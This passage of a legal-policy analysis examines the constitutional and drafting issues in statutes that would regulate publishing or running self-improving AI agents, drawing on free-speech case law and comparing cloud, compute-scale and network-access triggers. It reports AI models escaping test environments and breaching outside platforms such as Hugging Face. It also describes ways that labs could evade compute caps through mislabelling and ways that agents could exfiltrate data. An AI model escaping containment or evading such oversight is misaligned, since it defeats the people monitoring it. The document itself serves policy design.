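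Naming the companies covered would create a different risk. A law that favours some speakers over others can be a disguised way of favouring what they say. The TikTok law named one company and survived because the Court found that TikTok's scale and a foreign adversary's control over it justified treating it differently. Naming the five labs in Becker's bill could be defended in the same way if their size or speed makes their runs more dangerous. That defence would fail if the list left out an equally large lab with allies in the legislature. Statute B avoids the problem by covering anyone who uses more than 1,000 chips.

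The TikTok law also exempted apps whose main purpose is posting reviews of products, businesses or travel. TikTok argued that this exemption was content-based. The Court did not have to decide, because the exemption applied only to companies that the president might designate later. If a drafter adds an exemption to Statute B, a court may have to decide whether it is content-based.

O'Brien argued that Congress had banned the destruction of draft cards to silence protesters, but the Court replied that Congress's purpose was no ground for striking down an otherwise valid law. One senator's angry speech about AI companies would therefore not invalidate Statute B. But a court will apply strict scrutiny to a law adopted because the government disagreed with a message, and it can look for evidence of that in the statute's findings, as it did in *Sorrell*. Mixed motives are harder to judge. In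 the TikTok case, Congress was concerned about users' data but also feared that China would secretly manipulate what they saw, which is much closer to a concern about speech. The Court upheld the law based on the data concern alone, after concluding that Congress would have passed it for that reason anyway. A clear record about containment would give Statute B similar protection.

Vagueness is a more practical danger. Ordinary people must be able to understand what a law forbids, and courts expect more precision when the law affects speech. For years engineers have used automated tuning software, which tries out training settings and uses the results to choose the next ones. Some of these programs use a statistical model to make the choice, and Statute B does not make clear whether such a model is an "AI agent". If it is, large labs may need approval for routine work, and Statute A would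 forbid sharing some ordinary tools. Statute B also does not make clear whether ten linked runs of 200 chips each count together, or whether an employee who spends four seconds on a 3,000-line change has read it. The word "knowingly" helps, because it protects people who did not realise that the statute applied to them. A better statute would define an AI agent as a language model that writes and executes code, and would count linked runs together.

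In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American human-rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute forbade giving such organisations "material support", including training and expert advice. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and should face only the *O'Brien* test. The Court applied a more demanding test because, although the statute might generally be aimed at conduct, the group would break it by communicating a message. It still upheld the ban by six votes to three. The majority deferred to the government's view of the danger and noted that the group remained free to say what it liked independently of the organisation.

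Prosecutors could create the same problem under Statute B by charging people who contributed only advice to a run. A professor who explains to an operator why a loop keeps crashing has arguably helped to run it. The statute should define running as starting or controlling the program, and exclude general advice. An operator who types an instruction to the agent is also using words, but they are addressed to a machine, and under *Vartuli* such communication is not protected. This distinction will get harder to apply as more of the work of running software is done through conversation.

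### Minnesota's ban on nudification software

A lawsuit in Minnesota is already testing a rule about what AI software may do. In May 2026 the state banned "nudification", the use of AI to turn a picture of a real person into a realistic image that exposes an intimate part of the body. The law applies to companies that let people access, download or use software for this purpose. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits and generates images, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect.

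The state argues that it is regulating a tool. Its brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), relies on *Corley*, *Green* and a 2026 Third Circuit ruling about code for 3D-printing guns. The state points out that xAI can switch off the nudifying feature and leave the rest of Grok Imagine alone. Anyone may still make the same picture by hand in Photoshop. The state also says that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because the images belong to its users and xAI claims to forbid users from making them.

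xAI calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban". Fortune (2026) reports its complaint that the definition of an intimate part includes body parts that people routinely show in public. According to the state's brief, xAI also objects that the law has no exceptions for political or artistic images or for consenting people, and that a company can be liable without knowing what a user has done. It thinks the state should rely on existing laws against spreading such images. Minnesota replies that the harm begins when the software makes the image, and that those laws have not stopped it.

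In *strict scrutiny*, Masnick and Gellis's collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick argues in detail that Minnesota's new law on nudification apps is clearly unconstitutional, though he has no sympathy for the apps. He compares it with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020, even under strict scrutiny. The court did so largely because that law applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, and because it had seven exemptions. The new law lacks those limits. The state replies that it had to regulate the software because more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

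No court has yet said which side is right. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law but did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He held that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts do not usually grant such an order unless they think the appeal has a reasonable chance, so this is mildly bad news for Minnesota, but the order does not show which argument the judges found plausible.

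Minnesota's law is harder to defend than Statute B because an official applying it has to look at a picture and decide what it shows, and the pictures exist for people to look at. Statute B applies regardless of what an agent's output depicts or means. If xAI wins because Minnesota's law depends on the content of images, the ruling will do little to weaken Statute B. A broader ruling that the Constitution protects what xAI calls the "tools of visual expression" would be a greater threat, because AI labs would argue that a self-improvement loop is a tool for making better tools of expression and would compare a limit on it to Minnesota's old tax on ink.

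A victory for the state might be more useful to the defenders of Statute A. Minnesota bars companies from making software available because of what it can do, and a ban on distributing working agent code has the same rationale. But Statute A also covers code that people publish mainly for others to read, whereas few people use Grok Imagine to study its source code.

The case also shows that the kind of challenge matters. xAI attacks the law as a whole, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. A lab challenging Statute B would find this difficult, because most runs on 1,000 chips have no audience and express nothing. Someone challenging Statute A would find it much easier, because nearly every application of that statute stops a person from publishing a readable text. A lab that objected to Statute B would probably do better to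 wait until it was refused permission for a particular experiment and challenge that refusal.

The appeal may also decide how much a company has to know before a state can punish it. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) considers this one of the main questions, because Minnesota can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a forbidden use. Statute B punishes only people who act knowingly, which should protect the statute if the Eighth Circuit rejects strict liability. But the same requirement would also exempt a cloud company that rents out 1,000 chips and deliberately avoids finding out what its customer is running.

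## How other laws have separated publishing software from using it

American officials have already had to choose between rules like Statute A and rules like Statute B for computer viruses, cryptocurrency mixers, files for printing guns and programs that copy DVDs. In each case, some people could do harm with the software, while others had good reasons to study it or write about it. Congress, the Treasury and New Jersey differed in how they separated using the software from sharing it.

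### The copyright statute's bans

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, under which Corley lost, has one ban on using lock-breaking tools and two on supplying them. As the Second Circuit explained in his case, the ban on use applies to breaking locks that control access to a work, such as the scrambling on a DVD. The bans on supply cover tools for breaking those locks and tools for breaking locks that let a customer open a work but not copy it. Supplying a tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily to break locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for breaking locks.

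The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits people from supplying programs that remove copy protection, but not from using them. For example, a customer who can already open a film does not violate the Act by removing the software that prevents copying. Ordinary copyright law decides whether the copy itself is legal.

The record suggests that Congress banned lock-breaking tools because private conduct was hard to police. It gives less support to the idea that Congress first banned private lock-breaking and turned to tools only after finding that it couldn't enforce that ban in people's homes. The Second Circuit wrote that Congress feared digital copying was overwhelming the usual methods of finding and stopping pirates, and so tried to act before anyone had copied the work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 1998 report likewise described the bans on tools as a way to enforce rules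 about conduct. The rule for access locks was the new ban on breaking them. The committee saw no need for a similar rule for copying locks, because infringement law already applied to copying.

But the bans on tools came first. A 1995 bill that led to the statute would have banned lock-breaking devices and services without generally banning the breaking of locks. When Congress passed the final version in October 1998, the bans on tools took effect at once, but Congress delayed the ban on use for two years so that officials could study its effect on lawful users. Corley posted DeCSS in November 1999 and lost at trial, with Kaplan's final order issued in August 2000, before the ban on using such a program had taken effect.

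This weakens the argument that a rule on publishing software always needs a new rule on running it. However, pirating films was already illegal, so the ban on tools supported an existing law. A ban on sharing autoresearch would have no such law to support if running it stayed legal.

The courts upheld the ban on supply, but it was hard to enforce. Hundreds of websites were posting DeCSS by the end of 1999. The studios sent many of them letters demanding its removal, and some refused. Congress had shifted enforcement from copies of films to copies of a program, which are just as easy to make.

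### Sending a virus and studying one

Congress took a different approach to malicious software. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act now punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread from one computer to another and disabled thousands of them. A jury convicted him under the Act, which then focused on unauthorised access to computers. In 1994 Congress rewrote the provision on damage to cover sending harmful code.

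The offence requires intentional damage to somebody's machine as well as "transmission", a word that could otherwise seem to cover publication. A lecturer who gives students the code of an old worm to take apart has transmitted it but has not committed the offence, whereas someone who disguises the same worm as a game and emails it to strangers, meaning to wreck their computers, has.

Within weeks of Morris releasing his worm, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford published a detailed analysis of how it worked. Security companies now routinely publish such analyses of new malware, often with extracts of the code, because defenders need to recognise an attack before they can block it. A general ban on publishing malware would deprive them of that information, while many attackers would still have their own copies.

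The freedom to publish does not protect people who supply malware as part of a criminal business. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, pleaded guilty in 2019 to charges over banking malware that he had written and a partner had sold. The Act also punishes people who traffic in passwords, but only if they intend to defraud. In both situations the supplier's purpose matters, so sharing the same information is not always a crime.

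Congress could probably go further. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit's ruling on 3D-printed guns, Judge Cheryl Krause remarked that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate programmers' freedom of expression. The remark was not necessary to the decision, and she did not say how such a law would have to treat researchers. But it suggests that Congress has held back more because malware research is useful than because the Constitution forbids such a law.

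The Act would be a poor substitute for Statute B, though. An operator whose agent breaks out of its sandbox, as two of OpenAI's models did before they hacked into Hugging Face, may not have intended the break-in or the damage, so prosecutors would struggle to use an offence that requires intent. Statute B would require containment before the run, when the operator can still prevent an escape.

### Supplying a mixer and running one

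A cryptocurrency mixer pools coins from many people and pays them out to new addresses, so that outsiders cannot easily trace a payment through the public record. Some customers want ordinary financial privacy, while others are laundering stolen money. American law requires businesses that transmit money to register with the Treasury and take steps to prevent money laundering.

In 2019 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, issued guidance on how those duties apply to mixers. It treated service providers as money transmitters but wrote that "an anonymizing software provider is not a money transmitter". Coin Center, a group that campaigns for the freedom to use cryptocurrency, welcomed the distinction. A programmer could therefore give away privacy software without registering, but someone who used similar software to move customers' coins had to register. Statute B makes nearly the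 same distinction.

The distinction is easy to apply when one person runs the service. Roman Sterlingov was convicted of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction in September 2026. The court addressed ordinary questions about the defendant and the place of trial. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges found that prosecutors had tied his conduct to Washington and had reliable enough forensic evidence linking him to the service.

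Tornado Cash was harder to classify. Its core was a set of programs on Ethereum, a blockchain that many independent computers maintain together. Users deposited coins with the programs and later withdrew them to other addresses, with no employee handling either step. Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a co-founder, with conspiring to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business and to violate sanctions. According to Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* (2024), they alleged that the service let criminals, including North Korean hackers, launder more than $1 billion.

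Storm argued that he had exercised his First Amendment rights by writing code, but Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected that argument in September 2024. CoinDesk (2024) reported her view that the functional capability of code is not speech, as the Second Circuit had held in *Corley*. In effect, she applied intermediate scrutiny to what Storm was accused of doing with the code, and found that the laws served substantial interests unrelated to suppressing expression and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. She also saw no meaningful difference between Tornado Cash and other money-transmitting businesses.

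Her ruling has limited reach because a trial judge's decisions do not bind other courts. Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* notes that she gave her reasons in a conference call and did not plan to publish a full written opinion. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed business but could not agree on the other two charges.

The verdict does not make it a crime to publish mixing software, but it leaves developers less sure of when they become operators. Later that month a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges against a developer for running an unlicensed business if the software was truly decentralised and the developer never controlled users' money. Later officials can withdraw that promise, because it concerns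 how prosecutors use their discretion.

Statute B could raise a similar uncertainty because it punishes anyone who "runs" a loop. Karpathy does not run other people's experiments just by posting autoresearch. But a company that posts a loop, maintains a website for launching it and takes a fee from each run looks much more like an operator, even if customers supply the chips. The statute's drafter should say whether "runs" covers such a company.

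The Treasury also put Tornado Cash on a sanctions list in August 2022 to stop Americans from using it at all, and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, removed the project's files. Matthew Green, the computer scientist whose planned book on security research was at issue in *Green*, reposted a copy for teaching and research. The Treasury explained the next month that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, but by then a rule about transactions had already led GitHub to take down published code.

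When Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions, a federal judge in Texas initially sided with the Treasury. The digital-rights group EFF had raised a concern about developers, and it quotes the judge's reply that they could analyse the code and teach with it but "simply cannot execute it" to conduct cryptocurrency transactions. EFF was disappointed that the judge did not carry out a full First Amendment analysis.

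The passage comes close to supporting an execution rule, but it is now a weak precedent. The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment in November 2024, based on the wording of the sanctions law. That law covers property, and the court reasoned that nobody can own a program that nobody can alter or control. It did not rule on the First Amendment. The case is still a good reason to keep Statute B's clause protecting publication, because without that clause a cautious website may remove a scaffold that is legal to post.

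### Printing a gun and sharing the file

Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes files for 3D-printing guns and gun parts, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. A printed Liberator has no serial number, so the police cannot trace it. The company settled a dispute with the federal government over its files, and then New Jersey intervened.

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files for use by the state's residents, relying on general laws against public nuisance and negligence. The company took the files off its website but mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the legislature passed a more specific law, which makes it an offence for anyone except a registered or licensed manufacturer to print a gun or certain gun parts. It is also an offence to distribute digital instructions that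 "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make them, if the recipient is an unlicensed person in New Jersey. This covers distribution "by any means", including by mail.

A licensed manufacturer may still receive the files, so whether sharing them is legal depends on the recipient. Defense Distributed resumed online publication in 2020 but screens out people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. A similar rule for self-improving agents would let programmers send scaffolds only to licensed laboratories. Such a rule would suit a confidential industrial tool much better than code that students and independent researchers read on public websites.

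The challenge to the printing ban failed because Krause held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. The company and its co-plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, claimed a constitutional right to make guns, but did not allege that they or any of the foundation's members had tried to print one and been unable to. A lab challenging Statute B would also need standing. It should be able to name a particular run that the statute prevents, which would be harder for a group that only publishes scaffolds.

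The plaintiffs also argued that "may be used" was too vague, because one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. Krause replied that the test is whether the file can program a printer to make a gun, regardless of the user's skill. A jury can decide that as a question of fact.

The same words would work less well in Statute A. A finished print file largely fixes the shape of the printed object, whereas a scaffold's abilities depend on the model it is used with. A general coding agent "may be used" to rewrite its own files even if its author never had that in mind, so the phrase could cover much of the software that programmers use every day.

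On freedom of speech, Krause agreed with the older cases that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that courts should not assume it does. A person who claims protection must show that the use of the code that the law burdens communicates ideas. A court should consider:

- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom, including whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
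- what the code is for;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

This is a stricter approach than the Sixth Circuit's in *Junger*, which treated all source code as protected and considered its function afterwards. Krause rejected that court's comparison of code to a musical score. She reasoned that composing and playing music are always expressive, but code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She adopted Kerr's example of robbing a bank to teach bank robbery. She also compared code to navigational charts, which courts have treated more like a compass than a book because pilots rely on them as tools.

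Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not give the court enough facts to apply the test. The company listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value, but did not explain which files the law restricted or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those details, and it declined. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether the First Amendment covers the gun files, or whether New Jersey's ban on sharing them is valid.

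Both sides have misstated the decision's scope. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from a gun-control group, makes it sound as if the court had approved the ban. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the loss largely to technicalities and a thin record. This is more accurate but understates the importance of the new test, which lower courts in the Third Circuit must now follow. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reads the ruling as improving tech companies' chances of protection, provided they can persuade judges that their code is expressive.

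Zhang and colleagues could probably show that the Darwin Gödel Machine's code meets the test, because other researchers can study it to see how the experiment worked. Karpathy's page of instructions would be harder to defend, because the test depends on whether the recipient is a person or a machine, and the page is addressed to an agent. Publishers who sue in the Third Circuit could strengthen their complaints by stating who reads a scaffold and what those readers learn from it.

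The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). The plaintiffs then petitioned the Supreme Court, asking whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expressiveness (Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation, 2026). New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court then told it to do so by 26 October, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026). Edwards notes that a single justice can prompt such a request, so it does not mean that the Court will take the case.

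A ruling for the plaintiffs on that question would make Statute A easier to challenge, because programmers would no longer have to prove that each scaffold is expressive. It would affect Statute B much less, since that statute lets programmers publish whatever they like.

### When lawmakers go after the file

None of these laws began by regulating use and turned to publication only after that rule failed. Copyright comes closest, because Congress had punished infringement for two centuries before it banned tools for breaking digital locks. New Jersey banned printing guns and sharing their design files in the same statute. Congress has extended its computer-crime law several times without enacting a general ban on publishing malware, and the Treasury told developers of cryptocurrency mixers that supplying software was not money transmission.

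Lawmakers seem most willing to restrict a file when the harmful act happens in private and the file leaves the user little to do. A person could copy a DVD at home with a few clicks, and an unlicensed person with a printer could make an untraceable gun. In both cases the authorities would probably learn of the act only after the copy or the gun had left the house, if at all. A virus, by contrast, does its damage on somebody else's computer, and a mixing service usually has an operator whom prosecutors can charge. The file's other users also matter. Computer security depends on people who study malware, and Congress would have hurt them badly by banning its publication.

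The courts upheld a ban on distribution in *Corley*. New Jersey's ban remains in force, but the Third Circuit did not rule on whether it is valid. These are only two precedents, and both concern tools whose harmful use was already illegal or was made illegal by the same statute.

Self-improving agents do not fit this pattern well. Officials would have trouble detecting autoresearch on a home computer, as with the private acts that led lawmakers to restrict files, but nobody has shown that such a run causes harm comparable to that of an untraceable gun. A run on 1,000 chips could be much more dangerous, but it has an identifiable operator and requires far more than a downloaded file. The difficulty of detecting private use therefore supports a publication rule mainly for small runs, which have the least need for such a rule.

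If a legislature still wanted to hold suppliers liable, it could take the supplier's purpose into account, as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does. An offence of supplying a scaffold in order to help a particular unlawful run would cover a programmer who knowingly equips an operator to evade Statute B, but not someone who posts the same files for anyone to read. Prosecutors would have to prove the supplier's intent, which is difficult, but ordinary laws against aiding a crime already require much the same proof.

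## Choosing the trigger: cloud compute, scale or network access

A legislature could replace the 1,000-chip limit in Statute B with another number or another kind of trigger, such as the use of rented cloud computers or the agent's access to a network. The choice determines who has to comply and what an official must find out before the law applies. An official can get the number of rented chips from an invoice, but establishing whether an agent could have reached the internet is harder because someone has to examine the system it ran on.

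### Knowing the customer

A cloud trigger would cover anyone who runs a self-improving agent on rented machines. Its main attraction is that the cloud provider stands between the operator and the chips and already keeps billing records. Governments have long used banks in a similar way, by requiring them to verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer".

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would have made American companies that rent out computing power identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. It was still only a proposal in March 2025, and by then President Trump had revoked the Biden executive order that called for the reports on AI training.

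The department's export-control office, BIS, took a narrower approach in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Among much else, the rule listed as a red flag for cloud companies any customer headquartered in certain countries who wanted help training one of the most powerful models. That rule did not last either. The law firm Kirkland (2025) reported in May that the department had rescinded it and issued a policy statement warning that chips used to train AI models could help military intelligence or weapons programmes in countries such as China.

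These measures all concerned foreign customers, so an American hobbyist could have rented chips without answering any new questions. They also concerned training, which the policy statement defines as "feeding large quantities of data into the model while using optimization algorithms" to improve it. A rule on self-improving agents that copied this definition would not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine.

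Even a provider that knows a customer's name may not know what the customer is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examined how much a provider could work out without reading customers' code or data, drawing partly on interviews with six providers. Billing records are the most reliable evidence, because a customer can hardly falsify them. They show the type and number of chips and the hours of use, which together set an upper limit on the size of any run. Power consumption and the traffic between machines add more detail. In 2024, training one of the largest models required tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns and having little contact with the internet. A customer could disguise these signs, but doing so would probably slow the run and would be harder than faking a name or address.

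These methods suit large training runs much better than self-improving agents. A hundred short autoresearch experiments look like ordinary tinkering with model designs, whether an agent or a graduate student chose them. The Darwin Gödel Machine may not need rented AI chips, because its tests can run on ordinary processors while another company's servers run the language model. The cloud provider cannot read the customer's code, so it cannot see the deciding fact, which is that an agent is changing its own code without review.

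The company that supplies the model can see more, since it receives the prompts in which an agent asks for changes to itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips. For a request from an outside customer, the log would record the customer's key, the model, the amount of text and, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping it, the full transcript. The log is meant to measure what labs do with their own computing power, but an official could also search it for self-improvement loops. That would be far more intrusive than reading invoices, because the log would cover everyone who uses the model to write, including the columnist whose agent redrafts an essay overnight.

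Most of the runs that would escape a cloud trigger are ones that should be covered. The trigger would cover a student who rents one GPU for $3 an hour but exempt a company that owns 100,000 chips. An operator could also escape it by renting abroad, or by dividing a 1,000-chip run among four providers so that each sees only 250 chips. Heim and colleagues suggest standard reports that would let officials identify divided runs, but this would require collecting reports on a great many harmless customers. Renting is a poor trigger because it has little to do with the danger, though provider records are useful evidence that an operator has broken some other rule.

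### How large is a large run?

A scale trigger applies to the operator, whoever owns the chips. Suppose a laboratory runs eight GPUs for 30 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, but real programs leave chips waiting for data, so suppose the run achieves 40% of that speed:

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 8.3 × 10^21 operations

California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The laboratory's run uses about 1/12,000 of that, and at the same pace its eight GPUs would need nearly a thousand years to reach the threshold. Reaching it in 30 days would take about 96,000 chips and, at $3 per chip per hour, cost about $208 million, compared with about $17,000 for the laboratory's run.

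Statute B's limit of 1,000 chips is much stricter than a limit of 10^26 operations, because 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to perform that many. A chip limit is also more practical, because the operator knows the number of chips before starting, while the total number of operations depends on how long the run lasts. But an operator could avoid the limit by using 999 chips for twice as long. Adding a limit on chip-hours over three months would prevent this.

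The statute must also specify which operations to add together. If a lab gave 100,000 chips to a swarm of agents, each running autoresearch's five-minute experiments, the swarm would perform about 10^26 operations in 30 days. But each experiment would train a separate model using about 1.2 × 10^17 operations, some 800 million times fewer than SB 53's threshold. A rule about the computing used to train "a model" would therefore never apply to the swarm, even though Karpathy expects large labs to do something close to this. The count should include every operation in the loop, including those the agent's own model performs while deciding what to try. Otherwise the count for the Darwin Gödel Machine would be zero at any size.

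Even for ordinary training, a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer identifies frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributes much of recent progress to better algorithms. The next day, in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether it is bad news depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that methods that arrived in 2026 let a developer do with 10^26 operations what recently took three times as many.

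If that guess is right, a fixed threshold becomes a third as strict after one such step. The legislature could let an agency lower the number each year, though this would give operators less certainty. It could instead name companies, or combine size with revenue. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53.

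Some people in the industry would measure the result of training instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before its makers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Such a limit would account for better algorithms, but Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect the later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data in which three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss might push labs towards more of the later training, which has its own risks. A loop that improves only a scaffold would also leave the loss unchanged.

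Small runs arguably still matter less than large ones, because some improvements to training help little at small scale and a great deal at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that tested the design only in small runs might discard it. To find out which ideas are worth having, the lab must eventually test them in runs large enough for a scale trigger to cover. However, Davidson thinks the effect would probably not slow an automated lab much, so it is a reason to tolerate small runs but does not prove that they are harmless.

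The burden on speech is light, since the university experiment on eight GPUs could go ahead without anyone's permission.

### A share of the lab's computing power

Becker's bill uses a relative measure of scale, a cap on the share of computing power that goes to self-improvement. Its advantage is that it adapts to labs of different sizes. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects to duties of this general kind, arguing that nobody has an agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement and that an obligation to monitor it cannot bind anyone until they do. A lab can count chip-hours, but somebody still has to decide what each hour was for.

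A hypothetical lab has 100 million chip-hours available over three months, about what 46,000 chips provide. The law caps self-improvement at 20% of those hours, and the lab exceeds the cap by spending 30 million. Its managers then relabel some of the work. They call 6 million hours of the agents' experiments safety research because those experiments tested whether a new training method also made the model refuse dangerous requests. They call another 5 million hours product testing because the agents spent them trying out new versions on customers' tasks.

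| Use | Original label, millions of chip-hours | New label, millions of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 | 40 |
| Self-improvement | 30 | 19 |
| Safety research | 10 | 16 |
| Product testing | 12 | 17 |
| Idle | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The lab now reports 19% and complies, although every chip did the same work as before. The result also depends on the total. If the law excludes idle chips, the same 19 million hours are 20.7% of 92 million, and the lab is over the cap again. If the lab instead labels its hours accurately and rents another 50 million hours to serve customers, its 30 million research hours become exactly 20% of the new total. It could also pay a contractor to do 13 million hours of the research on chips that the lab does not count, leaving 17 million hours out of 87 million, or 19.5%.

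Dean and Larsen treat mislabelling and outside computing as two of the most worrying loopholes, partly because staff can fall into both without meaning to deceive anyone. In their example, a lab under no limit devotes 66% of its computing to making models more capable, and a lab that has agreed to slow down devotes 20%. The lab would publish its figures every two weeks or so, and an outside auditor would check them. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

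That sample would almost certainly include some of the invented lab's relabelled work, which makes up 11 million of the 33 million hours now labelled as safety research or product testing. Each draw has a one-in-three chance of landing on it, so the chance that all 30 draws miss is about one in 190,000. It would be harder for the auditor to recognise the project as mislabelled from a description the lab wrote.

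Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could bring the error as low as about 6%, even if a lab were trying to cheat. Even then, a lab that reports 19% could be above a 20% cap, whether the error is six percentage points or 6% of the reported figure. A statute could allow for this by setting the cap below the level legislators want, or by penalising only labs that clearly exceed it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful work as capabilities work. The simplest definition, they note, would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some kinds of work so that labs can spend the rest of their computing on safety and on serving the public, but they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development if those proved too hard to judge. Under their approach,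 the 11 million hours would probably count as capabilities work again, as would some genuine safety research that happens to make models better. A lab near its cap might cut that research first.

Labeling experiments as safety or capability research also creates a legal risk that a plain limit on chips avoids. If the law permits more of one than the other, a lab would argue that the rule is content-based because officials must sort research by its subject. The government's reply, based on *City of Austin*, is stronger if the definition concerns what the run changes, such as the weights or tools of a model that the lab will use in later research, than if it concerns the researchers' aims.

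Labs can at least produce the figures. In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and promised outside evaluators access to its internal data. A cap on the share may be workable for five companies with on-site auditors, but it would be a poor rule for anyone else.

### What counts as network access

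A network trigger targets one kind of accident, in which an agent gets into somebody else's computers. Newsroom America reports that Newsom's recommendations followed dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The best known of these, the Hugging Face breach, fell below the threshold at which SB 53 requires a report, according to the state (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

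A ban on loops "connected to the internet" would be too vague, since nearly every computer is connected to something. The condition needs wording that an inspector can test:

> A self-improving agent has network access if a program with the agent's permissions can cause data to reach a computer outside the operator's listed enclosure. A connection to a listed language model does not count if the agent cannot alter the connection and the model cannot contact other computers on the agent's behalf.

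To apply a network-access trigger, an inspector puts a small program where the agent will run and gives it the same permissions as the agent. The program tries to send a message to a server that the inspector controls by connecting directly, requesting a web page, installing a software package, and asking the language model to fetch a page. If nothing arrives at the server, the run passes. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever someone changes the enclosure.

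The last part of the wording matters because companies sell models that can search the web, and an agent allowed to contact only such a model could still reach the internet through it. Letting the agent read web pages but not post would not solve the problem, since it can put a stolen password into the address of a page it requests. Researchers who want their agent to read papers could copy the papers into the enclosure first.

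The test detects access that was left open, but an agent that passes it could still find another way out. OpenAI's models escaped an environment that was supposed to contain them. The statute should therefore keep Statute B's other conditions, on logs and on stopping the run.

A network access trigger covers people whom the other two do not. Someone who follows Karpathy's advice and switches off the permission prompts on a home computer has probably given the agent network access. The hobbyist could comply fairly easily by cutting the connection or allowing only the listed model. But the trigger would never apply to large sealed runs, so a lab could give a self-improving agent 100,000 chips in a closed data centre and then carry the finished model out on a drive.

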